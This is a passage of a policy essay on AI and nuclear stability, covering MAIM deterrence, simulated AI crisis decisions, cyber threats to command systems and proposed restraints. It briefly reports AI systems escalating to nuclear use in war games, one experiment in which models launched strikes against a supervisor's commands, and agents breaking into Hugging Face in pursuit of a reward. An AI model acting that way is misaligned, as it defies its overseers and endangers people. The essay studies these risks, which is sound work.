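Critics began testing MAIM almost at once. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis checked it against seven conditions for deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney made their own list of seven features that made MAD work, and found four missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful.

A nuclear attack is usually easy to see coming. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but not the research going on inside. A foreign intelligence agency would know less about a new model than its developers do, and Abecassis points out that even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that its abilities can improve considerably after training.

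He also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection, but without inspection a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments already spy on AI projects and that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. If so, deterrence depends on weak security, which companies have strong reasons to fix. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney accepts that people who want MAIM to work might therefore oppose the strongest level of cybersecurity for AI companies.

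Even with good intelligence, a state would need to know when to act. The leader could use salami slicing, automating its research a little at a time so that no single step seemed worth a war. Abecassis adds that fully automated research is about the latest possible trigger and leaves very little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be enough time, because in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence.

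They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This example supports their argument less than it might seem to, because a national blackout would be sudden and obvious. AI already does part of the work of AI research, and its share can keep growing without any such event.

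It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed both sides but never halted either, though he admits the sample is small.

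Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised the problem of scale in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised the objection as that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's frontier projects need data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Their case is good as long as training remains concentrated in a few places, but it gets weaker if developers learn to spread the work across many sites.

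A state that can attack must also be willing to face the response. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Rehman and colleagues also asked why the threat of sabotage would make a state stop. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. That would be useful, but it would achieve much less than preventing a bid for dominance.

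The last condition is that the losing side can still respond. Under MAD, a country could absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so it didn't have to hurry. Under MAIM, the laggard can sabotage the leader only until the leader's AI becomes good enough to prevent it. The laggard therefore has a reason to attack early and on weak evidence. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

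Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that clearer signals would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine that prescribes it. But if governments come to treat sabotage as legitimate self-defence, they may resort to it sooner.

Fearon's argument creates a further problem for MAIM. A nuclear-armed laggard has little reason to start a war if nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, because it wouldn't face domination. If deterrence wouldn't survive, the laggard has to attack before superintelligence arrives, while the leader can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage might avoid that choice, but it is also the kind of attack most likely to cause only a delay.

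In December 2025, Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, and a 60% chance that it would then carry out sabotage serious enough to cause a delay of at least six months. He put the chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The estimates are one person's guesses, and he acknowledges that the steps influence each other. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down.

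Other strategists draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient, so that the United States can deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI.

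Nuclear history alone can't settle whether data centres should be left vulnerable or protected, because Cold War stability depended on both vulnerable cities and well-protected weapons. A data centre resembles a city because its owner would hate to lose it, and a missile silo because the rival fears what it might produce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would leave it exposed like a city, while Frelinger and Mueller would protect it like a weapon, so both sides can cite nuclear precedent.

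### What a failed analogy is good for

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the failure shows what to avoid. In the dispute over MAIM, for example, the comparison with MAD showed that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. Abecassis concluded that the trigger should come much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power in data centres, where rivals have a better chance of seeing what is happening. An earlier trigger would delay some of AI's benefits. Similarly, researchers considering an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that inspectors would struggle to monitor software, and many turned to controlling hardware instead.

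Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Ord, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, concludes that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, wouldn't stop the key ideas behind powerful AI from leaking. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety work at the end. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for safety depends on a lead that may not last.

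According to Hatz, nuclear strategy also supplies a vocabulary for describing how AI differs from nuclear weapons as well as how it resembles them, and its history makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to pursue international control of atomic energy, and the United States later proposed a version of it in the Baruch Plan. These precedents are a good reason to consider international control of AI, but they aren't evidence that it would work, since the atomic proposals failed.

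This defence of the analogy has limits. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI, so the review was likely to find scholars who considered the comparison useful. Those scholars also tend to examine the differences carefully, but a minister who hears a call for an "IAEA for AI" may not, and people can take warning from a failed analogy only if they know where it fails. There has also been only one nuclear age, so even careful historians can't be sure which policies kept the peace and which made no difference.

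## Identifying the uses of AI that make war more likely

Most uses of AI have little effect on whether countries go to war. A bargain that restricted all of them would be expensive and very hard to agree, so its designers need to pick out the dangerous ones. Four questions can help:

1. Does the use reward the side that strikes first?
2. Does it give leaders less time to decide?
3. Does it make it harder to tell which side is stronger?
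4. Does it raise the chance of an accident that hurts everyone?

If the answer to the first question is yes, that use of AI directly undermines strategic stability. Time matters because people need it to catch a false alarm before anyone fires. Uncertainty about strength matters because two governments can go to war when each expects to win. The last question covers disasters that nobody chooses, such as a mistaken launch or an AI system that escapes control.

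The questions apply to uses of AI rather than to the software itself, because the same software could count lorries at a depot or look for missile launchers in a forest. The table ranks the main uses from most to least dangerous, assuming a state adopts them.

| Use | Rewards striking first | Less time to decide | Hides who is stronger | Shared accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyber operations against nuclear command systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
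| 2. Letting AI order a nuclear launch | Little | Yes | Little | Yes |
| 3. Rushing to build superintelligence | Yes, if one side seems about to pull ahead | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Tracking submarines and mobile launchers, or improving missile defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| 5. AI warning and advice, with people deciding | Little | Depends on how leaders use it | Somewhat | Somewhat |
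| 6. Conventional targeting and drones | Somewhat | Yes | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| 7. Logistics, maintenance and translation | No | No | Little | No |

The order also reflects how much damage a failure could do and how easily the other side could protect itself. Launch by AI ranks above submarine tracking because nobody can undo a mistaken launch, while navies can make submarines harder to find. Advice ranks above drones because some of it will concern nuclear weapons. The ranking is a judgement, and anyone who thinks people would probably lose control of superintelligence would have reason to put the rush to build it first.

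### Warning and advice in a crisis

AI could make a crisis safer. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might be less prone to the emotions and blind spots that distort human decisions, and faster analysis of radar and satellite data could give leaders more time to think. If the analysis takes two minutes instead of ten, leaders gain eight minutes, unless the armed forces start planning to fire eight minutes earlier.

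Letting AI order a nuclear launch is the most dangerous of these uses, but governments can have reasons to want it. The Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation might also appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because people have less control over them. Having less control would also make it much harder to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

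Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still influence the people who decide. Rendall and colleagues worry that a model may miss something people grasp intuitively, repeat biases in its training data, or be manipulated by an adversary. An official with ten minutes to respond has little chance of noticing these problems.

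Conventional forces could also escalate too fast for people to follow. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls this a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. For example, one side's drones might jam a radar, and the other side's air defences might treat the jamming as the start of an attack and fire. Both sides could be exchanging missiles before any official understood how the fighting began. Brundage thinks existing hotlines may be too slow to help.

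### What AI models do in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave when they run or advise a country in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model, interact for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and each game began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

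In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a US-China crisis near Taiwan, and for comparison ran 80 simulated games for each set-up of three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts on this measure. The models also couldn't represent different kinds of people, since their choices didn't change significantly even when the imaginary players were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths.

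Payne's results are the most alarming. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the stated intention, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own escalation only 25% of the time.

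The rules explain part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so conceding usually brought a side closer to defeat. The scoring also left out the populations that real leaders have to protect. Random accidents could make a nuclear action more extreme than the model had chosen, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, while Gemini chose the third.

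The effect of deadlines is probably more useful to know. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. Even so, a model that looks cautious in one test could be aggressive in another.

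A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models across 151 scenarios, with variations. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. They chose nuclear threats more often, 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

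These results conflict less than they seem to. Payne counted a game as nuclear if either side used a nuclear weapon at any point, and an average game included about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from each escalation encouraging another.

More worryingly, Jensen and colleagues found that the models' answers were unstable. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question might therefore get different advice about whether to threaten nuclear war.

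The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes took into account, rather than bias.

A model's advice on nuclear strikes can even depend on the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them is always the winning move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

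Findings from other studies differ. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis scenarios. The models made similar choices to people at first but diverged in later rounds. The justifications they generated were mostly about stability and cooperation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on 12 models in which models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands.

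None of these studies can be used to estimate how likely governments are to start a war. Governments have allies, voters, rival ministries and leaders who are afraid of dying. Payne's and Jensen's studies also had no human players for comparison. The answers that models are allowed to choose from can also distort the results. In Jensen and colleagues' arms-control scenarios, GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

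Simulations are more useful for testing a particular model before a defence ministry relies on it. They can show whether its advice changes when it is given a deadline, when the question is reworded, or when the same question is asked again. The model has to be tested with the same instructions and tools the ministry will use, because either could change the results.

### Finding hidden missiles and stopping incoming ones

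AI might combine data from sonar, satellites and intercepted signals to locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that make retaliation possible. It might also improve missile defence, which would matter most after a successful first strike. A defence that stops 80% of missiles would let through 20 out of 100, but only two if a first strike had already destroyed 90 of the 100.

James Fearon thinks countermeasures would preserve the ability to retaliate. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment, which would depend on thousands of steps going right. Defenders could make this harder with cheap decoys. They could also move their weapons at random, and no AI can predict the result of a coin toss in a room it can't observe. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and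 China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

A state can also get around a rival's missile shield. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and the state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances, partly because it was concerned about American missile defence.

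Rendall and colleagues object that people may be unable to judge the limits of something far more intelligent than they are, much as gorillas couldn't work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if superintelligence can do anything, there is little point in discussing policy. He at least identifies what an attacker would need to do, and people who fear a disarming strike haven't shown how AI would do those things.

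Fearon's argument is weaker for the period before the countermeasures are ready. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed in the short run, and that states might respond slowly. He considers a planned attack unlikely but sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

Some countermeasures are also dangerous. A nuclear weapon hidden in a rival's city would preserve the ability to retaliate, but thieves could steal it, or the rival could discover it during a crisis. Fearon also suggests that states could program missiles to need no contact after launch, which he admits would be dangerous. This would protect the missiles from hackers, but nobody could call them off. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it does not make a first strike possible, because states may take dangerous measures to guard against one.

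This logic applies less to conventional weapons. Fearon notes that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, which would reward striking first. But he guesses that AI would favour defence overall, because attackers must cross ground and expose themselves.

### Cyber operations against command systems

*Nuclear command and control* consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and order it. Disabling this system could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles. But Fearon points out that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would have to quickly launch a physical attack or overthrow the government. A state that finds an intruder in its command network therefore has good reason to fear a missile attack.

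The intruder may only be spying, but the state can't easily tell. It may also never find the intruder. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had compromised its systems, and would then overestimate its own strength.

Fearon suggests that cyber operations could also make war slightly less likely. If both sides doubt that their own systems will work, they may be less willing to start a complicated military operation. This seems plausible for a planned invasion, but in a nuclear crisis, a government that expects to lose contact with its forces may feel pressure to use them while it still can.

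AI systems are already very capable at cyberattacks. In April 2026, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, in every completed run. That is a large improvement in eight months, even though the two models had their safeguards turned off, faced no active defenders, and had extra access at the start because of a set-up error.

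The institute's result concerns a company network, so it is better evidence about attacks on ordinary military contractors, power companies and logistics networks than about the ability to stop a nuclear launch. Fearon expects governments to disconnect the most sensitive parts of their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and to protect the rest with strong encryption and random codes on paper. That would help a lot, but some parts have to communicate by radio, and people and suppliers still need access to the others.

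AI agents may also go further than their operators intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations into the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. If a spy agency's agent did something similar inside a rival's command network, the rival might reasonably conclude that an attack had begun.

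### Attacking before the balance shifts

A *preventive attack* is one a state launches because it expects to be weaker later. The state's leaders would have to expect a large and lasting loss of power, believe an attack could prevent it, and prefer the risk of war now to living with that loss.

These conditions are hard to meet today. Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. The dispute over sabotage as a deterrent showed that the effectiveness of cyberattacks in stopping a rival's programme is unclear, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over an activity that looks harmless. In support, they cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive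 attack.

But the risk could rise quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power change. Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again, especially if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. Brundage adds that the superpowers had years to develop deterrence theory, diplomacy and contacts between their armed forces, while an AI breakthrough could change the situation within weeks or months.

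Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already risk a conflict over its status. If the Chinese government feared American superintelligence, it could see an attack on Taiwan as a way to slow American AI development as well as to take the island.

According to the collection's editors, Karl Mueller distinguishes three ways to discourage a preventive attack. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive, for example through openness or technology sharing. Threats work poorly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Sharing could help discourage sabotage, but only if the laggard expects it to continue after the leader has pulled ahead, which is again the commitment problem.

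### Haste and the triple risk

Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk of defeat, war and loss of control. The risk of defeat is a weak argument against racing, because a state that stays out can also fall behind. The risks of war and loss of control are stronger arguments, because a more intense race makes both more likely.

A race leaves less time for safety research, draws staff and money away from it, and encourages secrecy that makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. It also makes rivals less willing to cooperate on safety, even though neither would benefit if the other lost control of its AI.

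Brundage sees signs of this among companies. In 2025, leading developers typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a model before releasing it. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing procedures could explain some of the difference, but he argues that companies should then have fixed more known problems before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

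Rendall and colleagues also describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone, however careful the others are. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If they judge independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will make the mistake and go ahead.

How likely AI is to escape control remains disputed. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measured only opinion, and an AI that seeks power wouldn't necessarily gain it. But the risk of losing control of AI doesn't depend on hostility between states, and the country that won the race would suffer too, so this is the danger that rivals have the most shared interest in preventing.

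### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make the world more stable. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do and tend to assume the worst, so moving through it quickly would leave fewer chances for mistakes. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

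Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to an economy. If both sides used similar simulations, they might form similar expectations and be less likely to misread each other. She accepts that a shared system could spread the same error to everyone, and that leaders might trust it too much.

Brundage believes that speed is a large part of the problem, because it encourages companies to cut corners and leaves governments too little time to prepare for a crisis. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the period of uncertainty will be short anyway, and shortening it further would achieve much less.

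Kreps's case also depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, for example through published tests or estimates of computing power. A race gives them reasons to hide it. If they do, faster development leaves each side less time to find out what the other has built, which could worsen the uncertainty she worries about. Brundage therefore has the better case under current conditions. Kreps's would be stronger if governments first found a way to monitor the largest AI projects. Brundage also wants this monitoring, along with common safety standards that would probably slow some of those projects.

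## What restraint in military uses would require

A promise to use military AI responsibly restrains nobody unless it specifies something that armed forces will stop doing. Specific limits matter most for four uses that could each help turn a crisis into a nuclear war: launch decisions, the tracking of a rival's nuclear forces, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations against nuclear command. Governments have said the most about launch decisions, where restraint requires them to give up the least, and almost nothing about tracking, where they would have to give up a lot.

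### Nuclear launch decisions

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the phrase from the White House's account of their meeting.

The understanding required nothing new of the United States. It had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that people would take part in all critical decisions on nuclear use, and it made a joint commitment with Britain and France the same year. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to match it, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. China was slow to agree, and The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggested this might be because Beijing felt that Washington was coaxing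 it into a pledge that Washington had already made without getting anything in return. Congress has also called for a human in the loop in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

Most nuclear-armed states have now made some statement of this kind, but the statements cover different things. The fullest is General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025, which also quotes the Chinese-American and French-British wording.

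| Statement | What people are to control | Does it reach warning and advice? | Must states explain how they comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| France and United Kingdom, standing policy | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if the action is critical | No |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | The Assembly urges them to, voluntarily |

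The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight over the whole command system. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which AI won't "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states how they are implementing them. The resolution doesn't define control or oversight, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

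The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), which puts China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

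France and Britain therefore voted against a text close to their own policy. They may have disliked its repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons, or reporting on command systems to a forum of mostly non-nuclear states. The United States had a broader objection, warning in debate on a companion resolution about military AI of a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook.

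The 2024 understanding covers little of what happens before a president decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes that decision from the wider command system. The United States and China are both interested in putting AI into the wider system, which the understanding does not prohibit. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Yuan (2026), in a brief on Chinese views, describes similar hopes that AI will generate information for decisions and improve awareness of a changing battlefield.

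In September 2026, the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with President Trump added that "AI must be kept under human control". This statement is broader than the 2024 sentence but even less specific, since it names no weapon, system or decision.

### Approving a recommendation in minutes

Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, described a Cold War false alarm in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet missile attack. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes after a launch to order retaliation. He decided to wait for confirmation. The aide rang again and said that 2,200 missiles were on their way. About a minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The false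 alarm came from exercise tapes that someone had loaded into the computer.

In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan put the time for a decision at six minutes. The timeline below uses the longest of these figures, Gates's seven minutes, and adds an AI system that combines the warning data and recommends a response. The division of the seven minutes is only an illustration.

| Minutes after the reported launch | What happens |
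|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Sensors report missiles, and the AI system combines the data into one assessment |
| 2 to 4 | Officers review the assessment and get the president on the line |
| 4 to 5 | The president hears the assessment, the recommended response and two alternatives |
| 5 to 7 | The president asks questions and decides |

A person makes the decision, so this sequence satisfies the 2024 understanding. But the president has two minutes and probably can't find out how the system reached its assessment. The alarm in Gates's story ended because somebody noticed that separate warning systems disagreed. If software had already merged their readings into a single figure, the third phone call might not have come.

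Even a correct accuracy figure is easy to misread. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis has raised the chance of attack to one in a thousand that day, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. Estimating the chance of attack is mostly a political judgement about the rival's intentions, and a leader who sees "99.99% accurate" on a screen may never make that judgement.

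The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm may give commanders a menu of options that leaves out more creative ones. Slovic and Lin's *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) adds that AI can amplify people's blind spots and flood them with information. A War on the Rocks article on AI in nuclear command concludes that such problems persist even when people keep oversight and the system works as designed.

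But removing AI from warning systems altogether would be a mistake. A system that recognised the exercise tape within the first minute would have shortened the false alarm Brzezinski faced. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that well-designed systems could detect attacks more reliably and make second-strike forces more resilient. Jill Hruby, who has led the US nuclear weapons agency, considers AI relatively low-risk and probably stabilising when used for reliable communications and decision support, but opposes using it for automated retaliation.

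A military that wanted real control would therefore have to change its procedures:

- Keep at least two warning systems separate, and show leaders where they disagree.
- Give leaders the option of waiting in every briefing, with its consequences spelled out.
- Plant false alarms in exercises, and record how often officers reject a wrong recommendation.
- Stop relying on plans to launch before enemy warheads land.

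The last change, giving up launch on warning, would help most. A land-based missile takes around half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the seven-minute window matters mainly to a leader who wants to fire silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. A country that can retaliate from submarines the next day can wait. But giving up launch on warning would mean accepting the possible loss of those silo-based missiles, a much bigger concession than agreeing to a sentence about human control.

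CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended technical criteria for how and when to keep people in the loop on nuclear processes. The War on the Rocks article on oversight takes its model from civil nuclear safety, where regulators can set a performance level that any technology must meet. For example, officers might have to catch 99 out of 100 planted false alarms before a system could enter service. Agreeing on the terms would be difficult, because American and Chinese experts have not finished a common glossary, and the Americans' list of terms omits "meaningful human control", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).

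A rival could check almost none of these restraints from outside. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the forbidden Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that AI has no equivalent test. Governments could publish doctrines and the results of exercises, but a rival would have to take them largely on trust.

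Self-interest makes up for some of the lack of verification. Few leaders want to give a machine the power to destroy their country, so most would keep a promise not to, even if nobody checked. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack as much as the Soviet Union did when it built its "dead hand" system.

### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

No nuclear power has publicly promised to stop using AI to look for a rival's submarines or mobile launchers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, warns that even imagined improvements in such surveillance could push a state to fire first.

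A ban on tracking would be hard to write because armed forces need the same sensors for ordinary defence. A navy has to search for submarines to protect its aircraft carriers from torpedoes. China's land-based DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An American commander defending Guam would want to find its launchers to stop a conventional attack, but Chinese officers watching the search couldn't tell that this was its only purpose.

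China could ease the problem by basing its nuclear launchers apart from its conventional ones and making them look different. The United States could then promise not to attack the nuclear launchers without leaving its own bases exposed to conventional missiles. But separate bases would also show an attacker where to aim, so China would have to trust the promise before separating its launchers.

The pledge could instead limit how long a force tracks a target after finding it. A submarine moving at 5 knots for 24 hours could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles. A single detection therefore soon loses its value for a first strike. A navy that promised not to trail missile submarines continuously could still search for threats to its own ships. But it would lose the ability to sink those submarines at the start of a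 war, which some planners would consider the point of finding them. Compliance would also be hard to prove, because a country can complain only if its submarine's crew detects the pursuer, and a good pursuer stays undetected.

Under an agreement on *submarine sanctuaries*, each side would name an area of sea for its missile submarines, and the other would keep its anti-submarine aircraft, ships and submarines out. Each navy would have to redraw patrol routes, move or switch off its seabed sensors in the other's area, and give up some peacetime intelligence. It could still enter the area in wartime, but doing so would warn the other side.

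The owner of a sanctuary could detect most ships and aircraft that broke the rule, though quiet submarines and small underwater drones would be much harder to detect. Geography is a bigger obstacle. China would probably want a sanctuary in the South China Sea, but several neighbours dispute its claims there and the United States would be reluctant to leave. Chinese attack submarines could also shelter there between operations against American ships. And if a navy concentrates its missile submarines in one area, a rival that breaks the rule has less sea to search.

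Limits on exercises would require less of states. In the Stockholm agreement of 1986, 35 states in Europe and North America promised 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops, and accepted inspections they couldn't refuse. A modern version might require notice before a large anti-submarine exercise and ban rehearsals of attacks on nuclear bases during a crisis. Satellites and ships could observe much of the activity. Such an agreement wouldn't restrict the data that AI systems collect every day, but it would make a sudden surge of submarine hunting easier to interpret. Of these substitutes, notice of exercises looks the most achievable and sanctuaries the most useful.

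### Autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon* can select a target and use force against it without human intervention. The main American rule is Pentagon directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review many new systems before development and again before troops receive them.

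The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the situation, some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. The directive does change conduct, because officials must examine designs and commanders can't field whatever a contractor sells. But it is one government's internal rule, which that government can rewrite.

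Stricter rules would affect how many people an army needs. Suppose 1,000 drones each find a possible target every ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. That makes 100 checks a minute, which would take 50 operators working without a break. An army with only ten operators would have to fly fewer drones, accept delays, or let drones attack targets that no one had checked.

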